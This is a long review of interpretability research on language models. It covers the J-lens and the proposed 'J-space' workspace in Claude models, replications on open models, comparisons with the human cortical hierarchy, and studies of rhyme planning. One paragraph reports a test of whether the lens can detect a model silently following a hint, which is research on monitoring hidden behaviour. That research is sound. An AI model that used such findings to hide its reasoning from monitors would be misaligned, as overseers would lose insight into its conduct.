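The model normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal representations changed the answer to 6, although neither word appears in the prompt. Across 50 such two-hop questions, which require working out one unstated fact to reach another, swaps like this produced the expected new answer in 54 percent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

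The vector for "spider" might already contain a little of the vector for "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly and would not be evidence of an intermediate step. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect about 17 percent earlier, which is what we would expect if later layers calculate the answer from the concept.

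Another comparison tested whether the J-space plays a special role or is just one of several places that hold the concept. The researchers built a vector for each intermediate from average activations, without using the J-lens, and split it into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the vector's variance. Yet on 90 questions, swapping it changed the answer as intended 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for swapping the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, the success rate fell to 6 percent, so most of the remainder's effect had apparently passed through the J-space in later layers.

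A shared workspace should also let different tasks use the same representation. The same swap of "France" for "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent in response to three different prompts. In a larger test of 192 swaps across four categories, 76 succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases but swaps between small numbers never did, so the evidence for broad sharing is strong for countries and weak for numbers.

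The failures may come from the lens, which has vectors only for single tokens. Nanda notes that many models split numbers into digits, so a model's representation of twenty-two may match no token. An unstated "photosynthesis" shows up only as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. It averages the activations at the end of short passages that lead up to a word without containing it, then contrasts that average with those for other words. The J-lens became much less reliable as words were split into more tokens, but the template lens did not. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skipped ahead to the answer.

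### What the model can do without the J-space

Some tasks don't use the J-space even when it contains the relevant concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a recognisable language, such as Spanish, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when someone had inserted a French sentence. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks.

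In a second test, line length entered the J-space only when the model was asked about it. The model has to track line length to break lines in the right place. Yet while it continued a passage with regular line breaks, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping numbers did not move the breaks. When it was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in its J-space, and a swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

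In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words that the intact model was about to output, so that the removal would disrupt internal processing rather than the output itself. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-hop questions dropped to almost zero. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice exam questions, judgments of grammatical acceptability and extraction of answers from a given text were almost unaffected. Performance on analogies, summaries, translation and sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

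Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. But the tasks also differ in the kind of output they require. Those on which performance held up involve picking from given options, attaching a label or copying from the text, while most of those on which it fell involve producing something new. Performance also fell on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, although many of its questions require only recall. The results on mathematics problems fit the reasoning account better. The removal did much less harm when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps replaced some of the internal ones.

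The removal was also only partial, although Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes it as deleting the J-space entirely. At a typical position, the experiment removed ten of roughly 25 active directions. It shows that several abilities survive the loss of the J-space's strongest contents, but it does not show that they need no J-space at all.

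A smaller experiment found that the lower and upper layers of the workspace play different roles. Sonnet 4.5 read sentences that implied a concept. For example, it read about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and had to name either the country described or a different one. Across 63 items, removing the implied concept from layers 75–92 made the model less likely to say it under either instruction. Removing it from layers 38–54 hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept when asked, but made it about five times as likely to say the concept when it was supposed to avoid it. The lower workspace layers seem to hold a concept for further processing, while the upper ones seem closer to the intention to say it. This evidence is causal, but it covers only one kind of task.

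### Three sums in order

The clearest case of sequential steps is a calculation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which takes three steps, giving 21, 42 and then 49. They read the J-lens at the last token before the answer. None of these numbers appeared in the first third of the network. They then rose through the rankings together, but 21 reached the top first, at about layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers.

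A patching experiment confirmed the order without the J-lens. For each intermediate result, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations over many prompts where it had its true value, and again over prompts where it had another value. They then added the difference to the residual stream at one layer at a time. Changing 21 altered the answer only around layer 71, changing 42 did so around layer 79, and changing 49 did so only in the last few layers. Nanda finds this agreement between methods convincing, but adds that the sampled layers may make the steps look more sharply separated than they are.

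Swaps in Sonnet 4.5 show that later layers operate on these numbers instead of just passing them to the output. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 much more likely, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The model also represented "doubled", and replacing this with "tripled" gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

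These results are compatible with Csordás and colleagues' apparently conflicting finding that harder problems do not use more depth. Their depth score leaves out calculations that a model completes at a single token, as Opus 4.5 does here. Their other test, in which Llama models no longer needed a problem's earlier tokens after about halfway through the layers, is also compatible. All the numbers could have reached the last token by then, and the model could continue calculating there in later layers.

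The arithmetic case also weakens the inference that Llama's second half only refines predictions. A layer that adds 7 to 42 can change the current prediction without affecting later tokens, and so can a layer that refines a guess. However, the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B relied little on one another, which does not fit a chain of dependent steps. Either the two models work differently, or the word problems in the Llama experiment did not require the model to perform several steps at one token.

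Neither study settles whether longer calculations extend into later layers. Gurnee and colleagues showed the order of steps for one form of calculation but did not vary the number of steps. In their example, all three numbers began to rise together, so the steps may overlap. A direct test would be to give one model problems with one to five steps, forbid written working, and record the layer at which each result starts to affect the answer. If the last result appeared at the same layer regardless of the number of steps, the model would be fitting more steps into a fixed range of layers.

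### Replications and later tests

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to replicate the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They computed the J-lens from only 25 prompts, which should be enough, since Gurnee and colleagues found that even ten gave better results than the other lenses. The results, which appear in Nanda's part of the *External commentary*, were mixed:

- Swapping a concept changed what the model reported, but the effect was weak.
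- Instructions to hold a concept in mind had moderate success.
- Tests with intermediate concepts in another language and with misspelled words replicated.
- On two-hop questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept.
- Arithmetic and the planning of rhymes failed to replicate.

The two-hop result in Qwen may have a simpler explanation. The vector for "Paris" may be close to the vector for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction. The model could then find "something French" and "a capital" in parallel and add them, without first identifying the country. In Claude, swapping the intermediate takes effect earlier, which counts against this explanation. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, and says the arithmetic and rhyme failures may be due to experimental error or a weaker model. The strongest evidence for ordered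 steps still comes from Claude models that outsiders cannot inspect.

The same team found that when a text was ambiguous, for instance at an unexpected line break, the J-lens showed Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", which are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary. Words such as "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. Steering against the phrases made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The finding, which Gurnee and colleagues had not reported, is preliminary, but it suggests that the workspace can hold a description of the next processing step as well as its results.

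Tests on smaller models are harder to interpret. The post *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2. This is evidence against a workspace in every transformer, but it provides little evidence about large models, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have one. *Anthropic's J-Lens* measures the resources needed to run the lens and tests its quality on GPT-2 Medium, sometimes with only 32 samples, but makes no claim about a workspace. *JLence* rebuilds the method for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its Jacobians match direct numerical estimates to within about 1–2 percent. This confirms that the code computes the lens correctly, but not that the lens reads a workspace.

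A commenter on Nanda's review tested whether a published J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B could detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on new data and a method based on word counts scored 0.690, a difference that fell short of the margin the commenter had set in advance. On controls with no hidden behaviour, the lens scored 0.591, with a reported interval of 0.532 to 0.659. That interval is above 0.5, the usual chance level for such scores, although the commenter calls the result chance.

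In the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, the CKA comparison showed blocks somewhat like Claude's, but less distinct. Nanda counts four or five overlapping bands, two or three of them within the workspace. The general pattern of a middle region with its own kind of content therefore recurs in a second model family, but the division into exactly three parts does not. The boundaries of 38 and 92 percent apply to Claude and would need to be measured again in any other model.

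## Comparison with the hierarchy of the human cortex

The terms "sensory", "workspace" and "motor" come from neuroscience, which offers another way to look for stages. When people listen to speech, their brains turn sounds into words and words into meaning, and neuroscientists know roughly where and in what order this happens. If a model's layers match these steps in the same order, the layers might divide into similar stages.

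### The cortical hierarchy and encoding models

A cortical hierarchy orders regions of the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, by their distance from sensory input. For speech, the lowest region is the primary auditory cortex, which lies in a fold called Heschl's gyrus and responds to acoustic properties. The neighbouring superior temporal gyrus responds to speech sounds, and regions in the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes respond to meaning. Unlike a stack of transformer layers, this hierarchy branches. According to the review *Speech perception under adverse conditions*, most anatomical models include at least two streams, one leading towards meaning and another towards articulation.

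An encoding model predicts brain activity from the activations of one layer. Researchers record a person listening to a story, run the transcript through a language model, and fit a linear map from the activations $X_k$ of layer $k$ to the recording $Y$:

$$\hat W_k = \arg\min_W \|Y - X_k W\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2, \qquad R_k = \mathrm{corr}(X_k \hat W_k,\, Y).$$

The penalty $\lambda$ discourages large weights. Researchers compute the correlation $R_k$, called the brain score, on a part of the recording not used for fitting. Repeating this for every layer shows which one best predicts each region. The method works like a linear probe with brain activity in place of labels, and it has the same limitation. A high score shows that the layer contains information that varies with brain activity, but not that the model and the brain compute it in the same way.

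Brain scores are usually low. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) analyzed recordings of 304 people listening to stories for an average of 26 minutes. The recordings were made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. The highest score with layer 8 of a 12-layer GPT-2 was 0.23, or about 5 percent of the variance ($0.23^2 \approx 0.05$). Much of the rest is noise. They estimated the best achievable score by predicting each person's activity from that of the other listeners, and GPT-2 reached 60 percent of it.

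### Matching layers to regions

Caucheteux and colleagues also found a link between layer depth and the cortical hierarchy, but it concerns upcoming words. Adding the activations of seven future words, ending eight words ahead, raised the average brain score by 23 percent. In regions high in the hierarchy, the gain was largest with activations from deeper layers. The best layer for the angular gyrus, a parietal region, was on average 2.5 layers deeper than the one for Heschl's gyrus.

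A layer can gain more from future words than another layer and still predict the region less well. Suppose future words raise the score of layer 4 from 0.20 to 0.22 and that of layer 9 from 0.15 to 0.19. Layer 9 gains more, but layer 4 still predicts the region better.

Mischler, Li and colleagues directly compared how well the layers of 12 language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, fitted recordings from electrodes in the brains of eight epilepsy patients. They grouped the electrodes into 10-millimetre bands by distance from the primary auditory cortex and found which layers best fitted each band. Bands further away generally matched deeper layers. The match was closer in models with better benchmark scores (r = 0.79).

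The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase raised two objections in *Open reviews* (2024). Straight-line distance is a crude measure of position in the hierarchy, because a bundle of fibres closely connects some distant frontal and temporal regions. The correlation within each model may also be inflated, since neighbouring bands and layers are not independent and averaging within bands removes variation. He adds that any inflation does not necessarily undermine the difference between better and worse models. Mischler and colleagues obtained a similar result when they ordered electrodes by response time instead of distance (r = 0.89), which addresses the first objection but not the second.

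The main evidence against a match comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*. They used fMRI recordings of 49 English, 35 Chinese and 28 French speakers who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language, and predicted activity in 416 brain regions from the 12 layers of a multilingual BERT. In most regions, most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in how well they predicted activity. Where one layer fit best, its depth did not follow the cortical hierarchy. In English, for example, early layers gave the best fit in some frontal regions, where a shared hierarchy would predict deep ones.

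The similarity between layers, measured with CKA, fell steadily with the distance between them, but the brain scores hardly changed. Yang and colleagues suggest that the scores depend mainly on information about word meaning that persists across layers. This is plausible because the residual stream preserves early information by default. It also fits their finding that BERT's activations did not consistently predict brain activity better than fixed word vectors, which ignore context.

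However, the models received only one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average, so deep layers had little context to add. BERT also uses later words in the sentence, which a listener has not yet heard. To check whether this mattered, Yang and colleagues tested two left-to-right models on the English recordings. With GPT-2, the results again differed little between layers. Mistral showed larger differences between layers, but only in limited areas and without a simple progression up the hierarchy.

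### Matching layers to time

An fMRI image takes one to two seconds, so it cannot show the order of events within a single word. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025) therefore used electrocorticography (ECoG), which records from electrodes placed directly on the brain. Nine epilepsy patients listened to a 30-minute podcast. For each electrode, the researchers fitted a separate encoding model for every combination of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and 161 time points, which ran from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after. They then found the time at which each layer best predicted brain activity.

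The table gives the rank correlation between a layer's depth and its best time, for words that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly. It lists the regions roughly from lower to higher in the hierarchy.

| Region | Electrodes | Correlation between depth and time |
|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus | 28 | −0.24 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.94 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.80 |
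| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.96 |

In three of the four regions, deeper layers matched later brain activity. In the temporal pole, the first layer best matched activity about 100 milliseconds before the word began, and the last layer best matched activity about 400 milliseconds after it began. Llama 2 gave similar results.

Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, found the same order with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They had ten hours of recordings from each of three people and predicted model activations from brain activity, the reverse of the usual direction. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between depth and time was 0.99 across nine evenly spaced depths. Averaging removes noise, but the lowest correlation for any single model was still 0.85, for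 GPT-2 XL. Untrained versions of the models showed no such order.

These results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues because one set relates layers to places in the brain and the other relates them to moments of activity, sometimes within a single region.

### From the same order to the same stages

A correlation between layer depth and the timing of brain activity cannot show whether either sequence has stages. If nine layers formed three perfectly distinct stages of three layers each, and each stage matched a single moment of brain activity, the correlation would be 0.95. Two stages, of four and five layers, would give 0.87, and a steady progression without stages would give 1. Correlations in the published range are therefore compatible with both stages and a steady progression. Goldstein and colleagues noticed that some groups of GPT-2 XL layers peaked at the same time, as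 they would if the model had stages, but they point out that the recordings may be too coarse to separate these layers.

Any two sequences that change smoothly in the same overall direction could also line up. A brain region may gradually shift from the previous word to the current one, and a model's layers may do something similar without sharing any intermediate steps with the brain. Goldstein and colleagues tested a simple version of this explanation by replacing GPT-2 XL's 46 intermediate layers with artificial ones that lay on a straight line between the first and last layers, repeating this 10,000 times. The real layers matched the order of brain activity significantly better. This rules out a straight line, but the layers could still follow a smooth curve with no boundaries between stages.

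The very small p-values are weaker evidence than they appear. They came partly from shuffling the 48 layers into random orders, but neighbouring layers resemble each other in any trained transformer, so a random order is easy to reject. The effect also appeared in a separate statistical model that allowed for differences between electrodes and patients, so it does not depend on one unusual patient.

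The MEG study also tested untrained models, whose layers add to a residual stream too. If smoothness alone produced the match, these models should have shown it. But their activations hardly corresponded to brain activity at all, so there was little correspondence in which to look for an order. The control therefore shows that the match depends on training, but it doesn't show that training created the same stages.

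Context length is a more serious confound. When Raugel and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B single words without context, the correlation between depth and time was only 0.19 and not significant. With 1,000 words of context, it was 0.93. The model still processed each isolated word through all its layers, but their order no longer matched the brain's. The match may therefore reflect a gradual change in how much context each layer has absorbed, rather than a series of different tasks. Raugel and colleagues leave open whether context affects the match directly or through better language performance. They also found the match in Mamba, which has no attention layers, so the match does not depend on anything specific to transformers.

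The speed of speech can also affect brain scores. In Yang and colleagues' data, text models had their highest scores in the primary auditory cortex, although they never receive sound. Each fMRI image covers several words, so the input to the encoding model also reflects how many words the speaker has just said. Caucheteux and colleagues report that word rate alone predicts activity best in the same language network where GPT-2 does.

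This cannot account for everything. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) used scores for how much each earlier word contributed to a model's prediction. These scores explained brain activity that an acoustic baseline could not, including in higher regions. Word rate also cannot put the layers in order, because every layer receives the words at the same times. It would raise all the layers' brain-prediction scores together, which may be partly why the layers in the multilingual study looked alike.

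### Why middle layers fit best

In many studies, one group of middle layers best predicts activity in most brain regions. In the inferior frontal gyrus, for instance, GPT-2 XL's best layer on average was layer 22 of 48. Other layers might score well only because they resemble layer 22. Goldstein and colleagues checked this by removing what each layer shared with layer 22, and found that early and late layers still contributed to the predictions.

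Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, explain the middle peak by dividing the layers into two phases, one in which the model builds an increasingly rich representation of the text and a later one in which it narrows this down to a prediction of the next word. They used 20 hours of fMRI from each of three people who listened to podcasts, and estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent coordinates needed to describe its activations. Across the layers of four models, intrinsic dimension correlated with the brain score at 0.85 to 0.96 on average.

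In OPT-1.3B, both measures peaked at layer 17 of 24, where the error of tuned-lens predictions began to fall sharply. Several measures changing at the same layer is better evidence of a boundary than a match in order. It also fits the view that the later layers mainly work on the output. In Pythia-6.9B, the change was more gradual and the peak came at layer 13 of 32, which puts the proposed boundary at about 41 percent depth, compared with about 71 percent in OPT-1.3B.

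Cheng and Antonello measured nine checkpoints from Pythia's training to test whether a layer's position alone could produce the two peaks. The peak in dimension moved during training and settled at the same layer as the peak in brain score. Position alone therefore doesn't explain the peaks, but both measures may depend on something else that training changes. Yang and colleagues found no relationship between dimension and brain score in multilingual BERT, but its brain scores varied little with depth, so there was little variation for dimension to match.

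This result may also not be specific to the brain, since Skean and colleagues found that middle layers do best on many general tasks, and predicting brain activity could be another. The listeners were also following a story rather than choosing words to say, so their recordings offer little to compare with a model's output layers. *Large language models reveal the neural tracking of linguistic context* reports a similar decline in Mistral-7B's last layers and suggests that these layers contain more information about the model's response than about the text it has read.

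Brain comparisons also cast doubt on relative depth as a common scale. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, an ECoG study of several model families, the layer that best matched brain activity came at a smaller relative depth in larger models. Mischler and colleagues found that it came earlier in better models of the same size. If these layers do similar processing in each model, that processing does not occur at a fixed relative depth.

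### Feedback and recurrence

Within one forward pass, information moves only upwards through a transformer's layers, and each layer runs once per token. In the cortex, higher regions also send signals back to lower ones, and neurons within a region form loops that can process the same input repeatedly, so a region can take part in both early and late steps of processing.

This difference affects how to interpret the timing results. Goldstein and colleagues found that most of GPT-2 XL's layer sequence appeared over time within single regions, such as the inferior frontal gyrus. Two parts of that region peaked at almost the same time, on average 155 and 152 milliseconds after the word began. The layers therefore correspond to successive moments in one area, not just to a chain of areas. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that local loops may do over time what a transformer does over its layers,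 although signals from other regions could produce the same sequence.

If so, the cortex would be more like a looped transformer, which reuses the same weights at every step. Such a loop is well suited to refining an estimate, but Blayney and colleagues found that it can also go through distinct stages. The timing data therefore do not favour either hypothesis.

The brain also handles several words at once. *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain* (Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the brain keeps a short history of its inputs at every level, from sound to meaning, and that neural patterns for abstract features change more slowly. A transformer does not need to keep words active this way, because attention can retrieve them from earlier token positions.

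Another structural difference is that the residual stream has the same width at every layer. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* proposes training transformers whose representations shrink with depth, which might make them more hierarchical and easier to map onto the cortex. If these models matched the brain better, it would suggest the usual constant width makes the hierarchy less distinct.

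### Global workspace theory and ignition

Encoding models compare the content of layers with brain activity, whereas global workspace theory is a theory of how the brain shares information. In 1988, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain contains many specialised processors that work largely independently, and that a shared workspace makes selected information available to all of them. A person can then report this information, reason with it and use it for a new task. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version in which neurons with long fibres, most common in the prefrontal, parietal and higher temporal cortex, broadcast the information.

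The theory's best-known prediction is "ignition", a sudden, self-reinforcing rise in activity that spreads across much of the brain about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus that a person notices. A stimulus too weak to notice produces only a brief local response. At the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes causes ignition and sometimes does not. Researchers have to examine individual trials to see this, because an average response of 0.5 could mean that half the trials gave 1 and half gave 0, or that every trial gave 0.5.

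The workspace is also a bottleneck. While it holds one item, a person may fail to notice another or notice it only hundreds of milliseconds later.

### The J-space compared with the brain's workspace

Dehaene and Naccache find that the J-space, like the brain's workspace in this theory, is reportable, widely shared and selective, and matters more for flexible reasoning than for routine processing. They also note that a few J-space directions are strongly active while most are near zero, which they would expect if a continuous system were imitating discrete symbols.

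They list several differences too:

- Ignition is not fully demonstrated. The mixed-word experiment showed ambiguous inputs settling on one country, but Dehaene and Naccache also want evidence that contents compete for entry.
- The capacity may be larger than that of human working memory, which holds about three or four items.
- The J-space has no neurons of its own. It consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else, whereas the theory predicts specialised cells in the brain.
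- Activity does not sustain itself. The brain's workspace relies on loops, but a forward pass ends after the last layer.

Dehaene and Naccache see two partial substitutes for these loops. Successive layers can perform successive steps, as in the arithmetic example, and each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. But neither lets the workspace strengthen activity in the lower layers that first extracted the information, as ignition does in the brain.

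Gurnee and colleagues similarly limit their comparison mainly to function. They do not claim that a transformer reproduces the theory's full architecture, because transformers have no clearly separate input processors and share information within a single upward pass.

The commentary is expert analysis, but not an independent test of the theory. Anthropic invited it from people who helped develop the theory, and some of the experiments it discusses grew out of their exchanges with Anthropic's researchers.

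### Predictions and redescriptions

Some of the similarities follow from the method. The J-lens selects for words the model might say, so the J-space being reportable is not a separate discovery. "Sensory" and "motor" are new names for the lower and upper layers. The theory also does not predict that the workspace begins at 38 percent depth or that it occupies a continuous band of layers.

Other similarities were predictions that the experiments could have contradicted. Researchers did not select J-lens directions for their role in reasoning, yet removing them impaired performance on two-hop questions much more than on routine tasks. The theory also implies that a workspace helps override automatic responses. In a test based on this idea, Claude had to avoid naming an implied country, and it failed more often without the concept in its lower workspace layers. Both results support a functional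 division, but the J-space could still work differently from the brain's workspace in other respects.

The evidence for a bottleneck is more limited. When Claude had to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic, its performance fell moderately. This is consistent with a limited workspace, but a second instruction could make a task harder for many reasons. A stronger test would vary whether both tasks need the J-space and check whether they interfere only when both need it.

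Dehaene and Naccache also suggested adapting a test of learning across a delay. People can learn to link two stimuli automatically when the stimuli overlap, but seem to need the workspace when a gap separates them. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing J-space content impaired Claude's completions when other words came between the two linked words, but not when they were adjacent.

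This result is more surprising in a transformer than in a brain, because attention can reach the first word directly at any distance. But longer gaps may also make the task harder, and removing the J-space might hurt any difficult task. Comparing short and long gaps on which the intact model is equally accurate would separate the effect of distance from that of difficulty.

A further proposal, the local-global test, uses patterns such as AAAAB. The final B breaks the run of As, but becomes predictable once the whole pattern has repeated. People can detect the local change even during sleep, but learning the overall pattern depends on conscious access. If the theory is right, removing the J-space should therefore impair only the ability to learn the overall pattern. Transformers may not need a workspace to do this, because induction heads can continue a repeated pattern. If Claude still predicted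 the B without its J-space, the test would not measure the same ability in transformers as in people.

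## At which layers and tokens plans become readable

If the middle layers hold concepts that a model has not yet expressed, some of those concepts may be plans. But finding a concept there does not show that the model plans to act on it. A model processing a news report about blackmail will represent blackmail whether or not it is about to threaten anyone.

### Plans, intentions and topics

Here, a plan is a representation of a later output, and editing it changes the choices the model makes before that output. An intention is a plan for an action, such as sending a threat or picking option A. A topic is anything the model represents because the text is about it. Editing a topic can also change an answer. For example, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer about the number of legs from eight to six. The model used "spider" to work out the answer but was not going to say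 it, so "spider" was not a plan.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for a plan. In forward planning, a representation causes the model to produce a particular word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that word. For example, in the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" at the token "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" anyway.

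Decoding a future word from the activations satisfies neither condition. A probe could easily predict the future output of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting requires no plan.

### From "rabbit" to "morning light"

Rhyming couplets are a good test of planning because the second line has to end on a suitable word, and the words before it have to lead there. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found components that represented "rabbit" at the newline token between the two lines. When they suppressed these components, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which differs from the fourth word onward. When they inserted "green", which does not rhyme, the model ended the line with it. *What's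 the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) notes that these tests cover only a few examples from one closed model.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The edit changed a word before the rhyme, so this example meets both conditions. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda concludes that the model represents the final word and also works out which word would naturally come before it.

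The example gives less evidence about where the plan is stored. Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at every token position, so only the J-lens reading places the plan at the start of the line. That reading also depends on the choice of lens. In their comparison on rhymes, the tuned lens recovered almost none of the planned words because it mostly predicts whitespace at a newline. The word that changed came directly before the rhyme, so the swap shows planning over a much shorter distance than the rabbit example does.

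### A plan's position in tokens and layers

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested at which layers and tokens the rhyme could be read in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at a single token and layer. In the largest model of each family, the probes did much better at the newline than at the first words of the second line, even though the newline comes about eight tokens before the rhyme. In ordinary text, however, probes trained to predict the word eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency.

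The newline's advantage over the next token grew with model size, from 11 percentage points in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 38 in the largest. Probes at the last word of the first line did best in early layers, while probes at the newline did best in middle to late layers.

Ma and Rui used activation patching to test which of these representations the models use. For example, they took a first line ending in "fright", replaced the activations at one token with those from the same line ending in "fear", and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the percentage of second lines that switched to the new rhyme when they patched one token at all layers.

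| Model | Patch at last word of first line | Patch at newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |

None of the other ten models switched more than 7 percent of the time after a patch at the newline. So in most models the rhyme is readable at the newline, but changing it there has almost no effect.

Patching Gemma-3 27B one layer at a time also showed which layers carry the plan. In the early layers, only patches at the last word changed the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, their effect dropped sharply and patches at the newline began to work, reaching 63 percent at layer 33. Patching the comma between the word and the newline did almost nothing. The rhyme information therefore moves from the last word to the newline about halfway through the layers, and an observer who reads the right layer at the wrong token, or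 the right token at the wrong layer, would miss it.

Ma and Rui traced this move to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Copying the output of the top three heads at the newline had almost no effect, but copying all five switched the rhyme 46 percent of the time. In a stricter version, they changed the rhyme word only in the input to these heads, and the rhyme switched 57 percent of the time. Random sets of heads never switched the rhyme, and neither did MLP sublayers. The exact rates are uncertain because the test used only five pairs of lines. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 63 percent peak is 48 to 78 percent.

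The result at the last word is harder to interpret. Replacing a word's activations at every layer is nearly the same as giving the model a different word, so a model that can rhyme should rhyme with the new word whether it chooses the rhyme in advance or looks back at the first line only when it needs one. Patching the newline can understate its role, because the original last word stays in place and a model that normally relies on the newline could fall back on that word. Blocking attention to the last word while patching the newline would test this.

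### Small models, large models and short plans

Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion than Ma and Rui. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and describe planning as universal from 1 billion upwards. To steer a model from an "-ing" rhyme to an "-ight" rhyme, they subtracted the average activation for lines ending in "-ing" from the average for lines ending in "-ight", and added a multiple of the difference at one token. This worked at the last word in every model, but at the newline it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The newline result agrees with Ma and Rui's for the one of these models they also tested.

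The case for universal planning therefore depends on backward planning. Maar and colleagues took the models' second lines, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the last word again. The new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have made that rhyme more likely. In lines steered towards a new rhyme, the effect was about as strong for that rhyme. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steering towards "-ight" gave "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

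This is evidence that the edit changes earlier words, but rhyme may not always be the reason. Many common "-ight" words, such as "light", "night" and "bright", are also related in meaning. An average over lines ending in them may represent both the topic of light and the sound, and "golden" would fit that topic too. Rhyme families whose words share only their sound would give a cleaner test.

Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter test on couplets and found little backward planning in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They traced the computation with transcoders, auxiliary networks that predict an MLP sublayer's output from its input using a small number of active, interpretable features. The models showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Partway through, features for "near the end of a line" became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line,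 which supplied the rhyme sound. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another couplet, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, so forward planning was present.

The words leading up to the new rhyme also changed, but not in a way that prepared for it. With steering still on, the models were equally likely to produce the new rhyme after the steered words and after the original ones. However, steering may have hidden a small effect because it pushed the models towards the rhyme in both cases.

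The two studies are easier to reconcile if most open models plan only a few words ahead. Maar and colleagues removed a single word from each line, so a model could pass their test by choosing a suitable adjective just before that word. In Gemma2 9B, they found two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, that attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second. These heads affected the output only at certain tokens, usually near the end of the line. In four examples, copying just their outputs from a steered run reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the steering effect. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found features in Qwen3 14B that raised the probability of "night" shortly before the model wrote "in the night", but such features were present in only a small minority of couplets.

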